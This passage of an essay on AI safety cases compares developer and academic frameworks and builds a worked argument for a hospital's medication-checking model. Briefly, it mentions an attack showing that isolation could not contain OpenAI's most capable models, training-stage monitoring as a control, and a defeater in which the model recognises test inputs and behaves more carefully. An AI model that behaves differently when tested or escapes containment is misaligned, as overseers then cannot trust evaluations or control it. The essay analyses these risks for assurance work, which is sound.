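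The Institute's researchers have some answers to this. Hilton and colleagues do discuss steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues find the discussion thin. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues reason that nobody can test for types of attack that nobody yet understands, so they also propose watching for new attacks after release. They publish eight defeaters to their own argument, with hints on how a developer might deal with them, which is more than a company would do if it only wanted approval. A decision to release a model also needs its own argument, because many more people can then use or misuse it.

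OpenAI's documents from the autumn of 2026 cover more of a model's life. Its September guidelines for safety cases during training address technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the time from training to release into research, internal use and external use. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the document requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. Before release, OpenAI also re-examines warnings from internal use, and outsiders test its most capable models.

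This answers the complaint that developers look for problems only at release, but it only partly meets the demand for an argument from design. A review at each stage can show that a model passed, while Feakins and colleagues want to know what reason the developer had to expect it to pass. According to the same news report, OpenAI holds that research does not yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it relies on isolation and monitoring at that stage. This suggests that developers cannot yet make a strong safety argument from how they train these models.

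The Hugging Face attack supports Feakins and colleagues on one point, because OpenAI's training records contained signs of the hazard. A safety case that began with training would have given someone a reason to look through those records, though they might still have missed the signs. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative from the University of York, where Feakins also works. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the approach covers the whole system instead of the AI model alone. It suits the hospital, whose safety depends as much on pharmacists as on the model. A developer whose model has millions of users will find the whole system harder to describe.

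### Judging what is acceptable

Even with a perfect estimate, the hospital would still have to decide whether 14 dangerous orders a year is acceptable. Under the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", it must keep reducing the risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate. Suppose a second checker from another supplier would cost £40,000 a year and stop 5 of the 14 orders. The hospital would struggle to call £8,000 per dangerous order stopped grossly disproportionate. However, most of the 14 comes from doubt about the trial, so the benefit is uncertain too. The second checker would help less if the doubt concerns misleading notes that both models read than if it concerns a weakness of one model. The hospital can at least list in the safety case the measures it rejected and explain why.

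Another principle requires a new system to be no worse than the one it replaces. French railway engineers call this GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". If 25 dangerous orders a year got through before the hospital adopted the model, a bound of 14 looks like an improvement. The improvement may be larger, because the 25 are only those that somebody noticed. But the model could meet the principle by protecting most patients better while putting readmitted patients at greater risk, which the hospital might not accept. The principle also sets a low standard if the old system was poor. The AI Security Institute's template includes a similar comparison for "uplift", the extra ability a model gives attackers.

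Car and aircraft makers also have standards that set how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, so its developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. Their hypothetical example sets the limit for a new kind of attack at a billion dollars, and they acknowledge that the example counts only financial harm.

Sometimes there is no credible number to compare with a limit. Barrett and colleagues describe this problem for new types of cyberattack. A developer that cannot test for these attacks may promise to monitor for them instead. But the monitoring could miss an attack, and assessing that risk requires knowing something about the attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, by arguing that the system could withstand or recover from a failure whatever its cause.

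The hospital can do several things that require no failure rate:

- It can require a second signature for the 20 drugs most likely to kill in overdose, whatever the model's verdict.
- It can introduce the model on one ward at a time, so that an unknown weakness affects fewer patients.
- It can decide beforehand that two unexplained misses in a month will suspend the model, which makes it harder to explain them away later.

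OpenAI's November document also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another prevents the harm, limits it or alerts someone who can step in. Such an argument can be made without a probability, but it requires a reason to think the layers won't fail together. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models.

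### A short argument for the hospital

The hospital has decided that it can accept 20 dangerous orders a year, or 1 in 100, getting past both the model and the human checks. A short version of its argument might contain the lines below. The last column shows what would change if the team treated learned behaviour as a separate category of uncertainty.

| Line | Text | With a separate category |
|---|---|---|
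| Claim | For the next year, a dangerous order has at most a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the model and the human checks. | No change |
| Scope | Adult inpatients, typed orders, version 3 of the model, and the medicines committee's definition of "dangerous" | No change |
| Evidence A | The model flagged all 4,602 dangerous orders in the trial. | No change |
| Evidence B | In past records, staff stopped nine in ten dangerous orders that had no alert. | No change |
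| Side-claim A | The trial orders represent those on the wards, and the model treats both alike. | Becomes two side-claims |
| Side-claim B | Staff will stay as careful as before, including on orders that the model misses. | No change |
| Rebutting defeater | A similar hospital using version 3 recorded nine such orders in three months. | No change |
| Undermining defeater | The two pharmacists who judged the trial orders may overlook the same dangers as the model. | No change |
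| Undercutting defeater | The model may recognise the trial's format and check those orders more carefully. | Moves under the new heading |
| Residual doubt | There is a 5% chance that the trial does not represent the wards. | Becomes two figures, such as 3% and 2% |
| Review | The team reviews the argument after any update, new ward or unexplained miss. | May require a full retrial after further training |

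Nine orders in three months is 36 a year, so the rebutting defeater would refute the claim if it applied here. The team finds that all nine involved old approval notes. Its own supplier removes such notes before the record reaches the model, and did so throughout the trial. This answers the objection, but the scope now has to include "with old approval notes removed", because the claim is false without that condition.

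The undermining defeater is harder to answer. The team asks a pharmacist from another hospital to review 600 orders that both the model and the original pharmacists passed, and the pharmacist finds none that are dangerous. This shows only that the share of dangerous orders among those passed by both is probably below 0.5%. If both pass 200,000 orders a year, as many as 1,000 of them could be dangerous. The team would learn more by starting from patients who came to harm and checking whether the model and the pharmacists had both passed their orders.

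To address the undercutting defeater, the team compares the model's verdicts on the same orders in the trial and ward formats. If the verdicts agree, the team might reduce its doubt about test recognition from 2% to 0.5%, and the bound would fall from about 14 orders a year to 11. This test would be just as useful if the team had classified the defeater as "lack of knowledge".

A separate category therefore changes the argument's structure more than its claims. Splitting the side-claim is probably the most useful change, because a reviewer might otherwise accept evidence that the orders are alike as evidence that the model treats them alike. Splitting the residual doubt into 3% and 2% leaves the bound at 5%.

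Assurance 2.0 also requires someone to accept the residual doubt explicitly, and allows this only for minor doubts. Each percentage point of doubt about the trial adds about two orders a year to the bound, so 5% adds about ten, which is half the hospital's limit of 20 and hardly minor. Whoever accepts that doubt should know that the 5% is a judgement about the trial, and that the other safeguard is a pharmacist who may have read the same misleading note.
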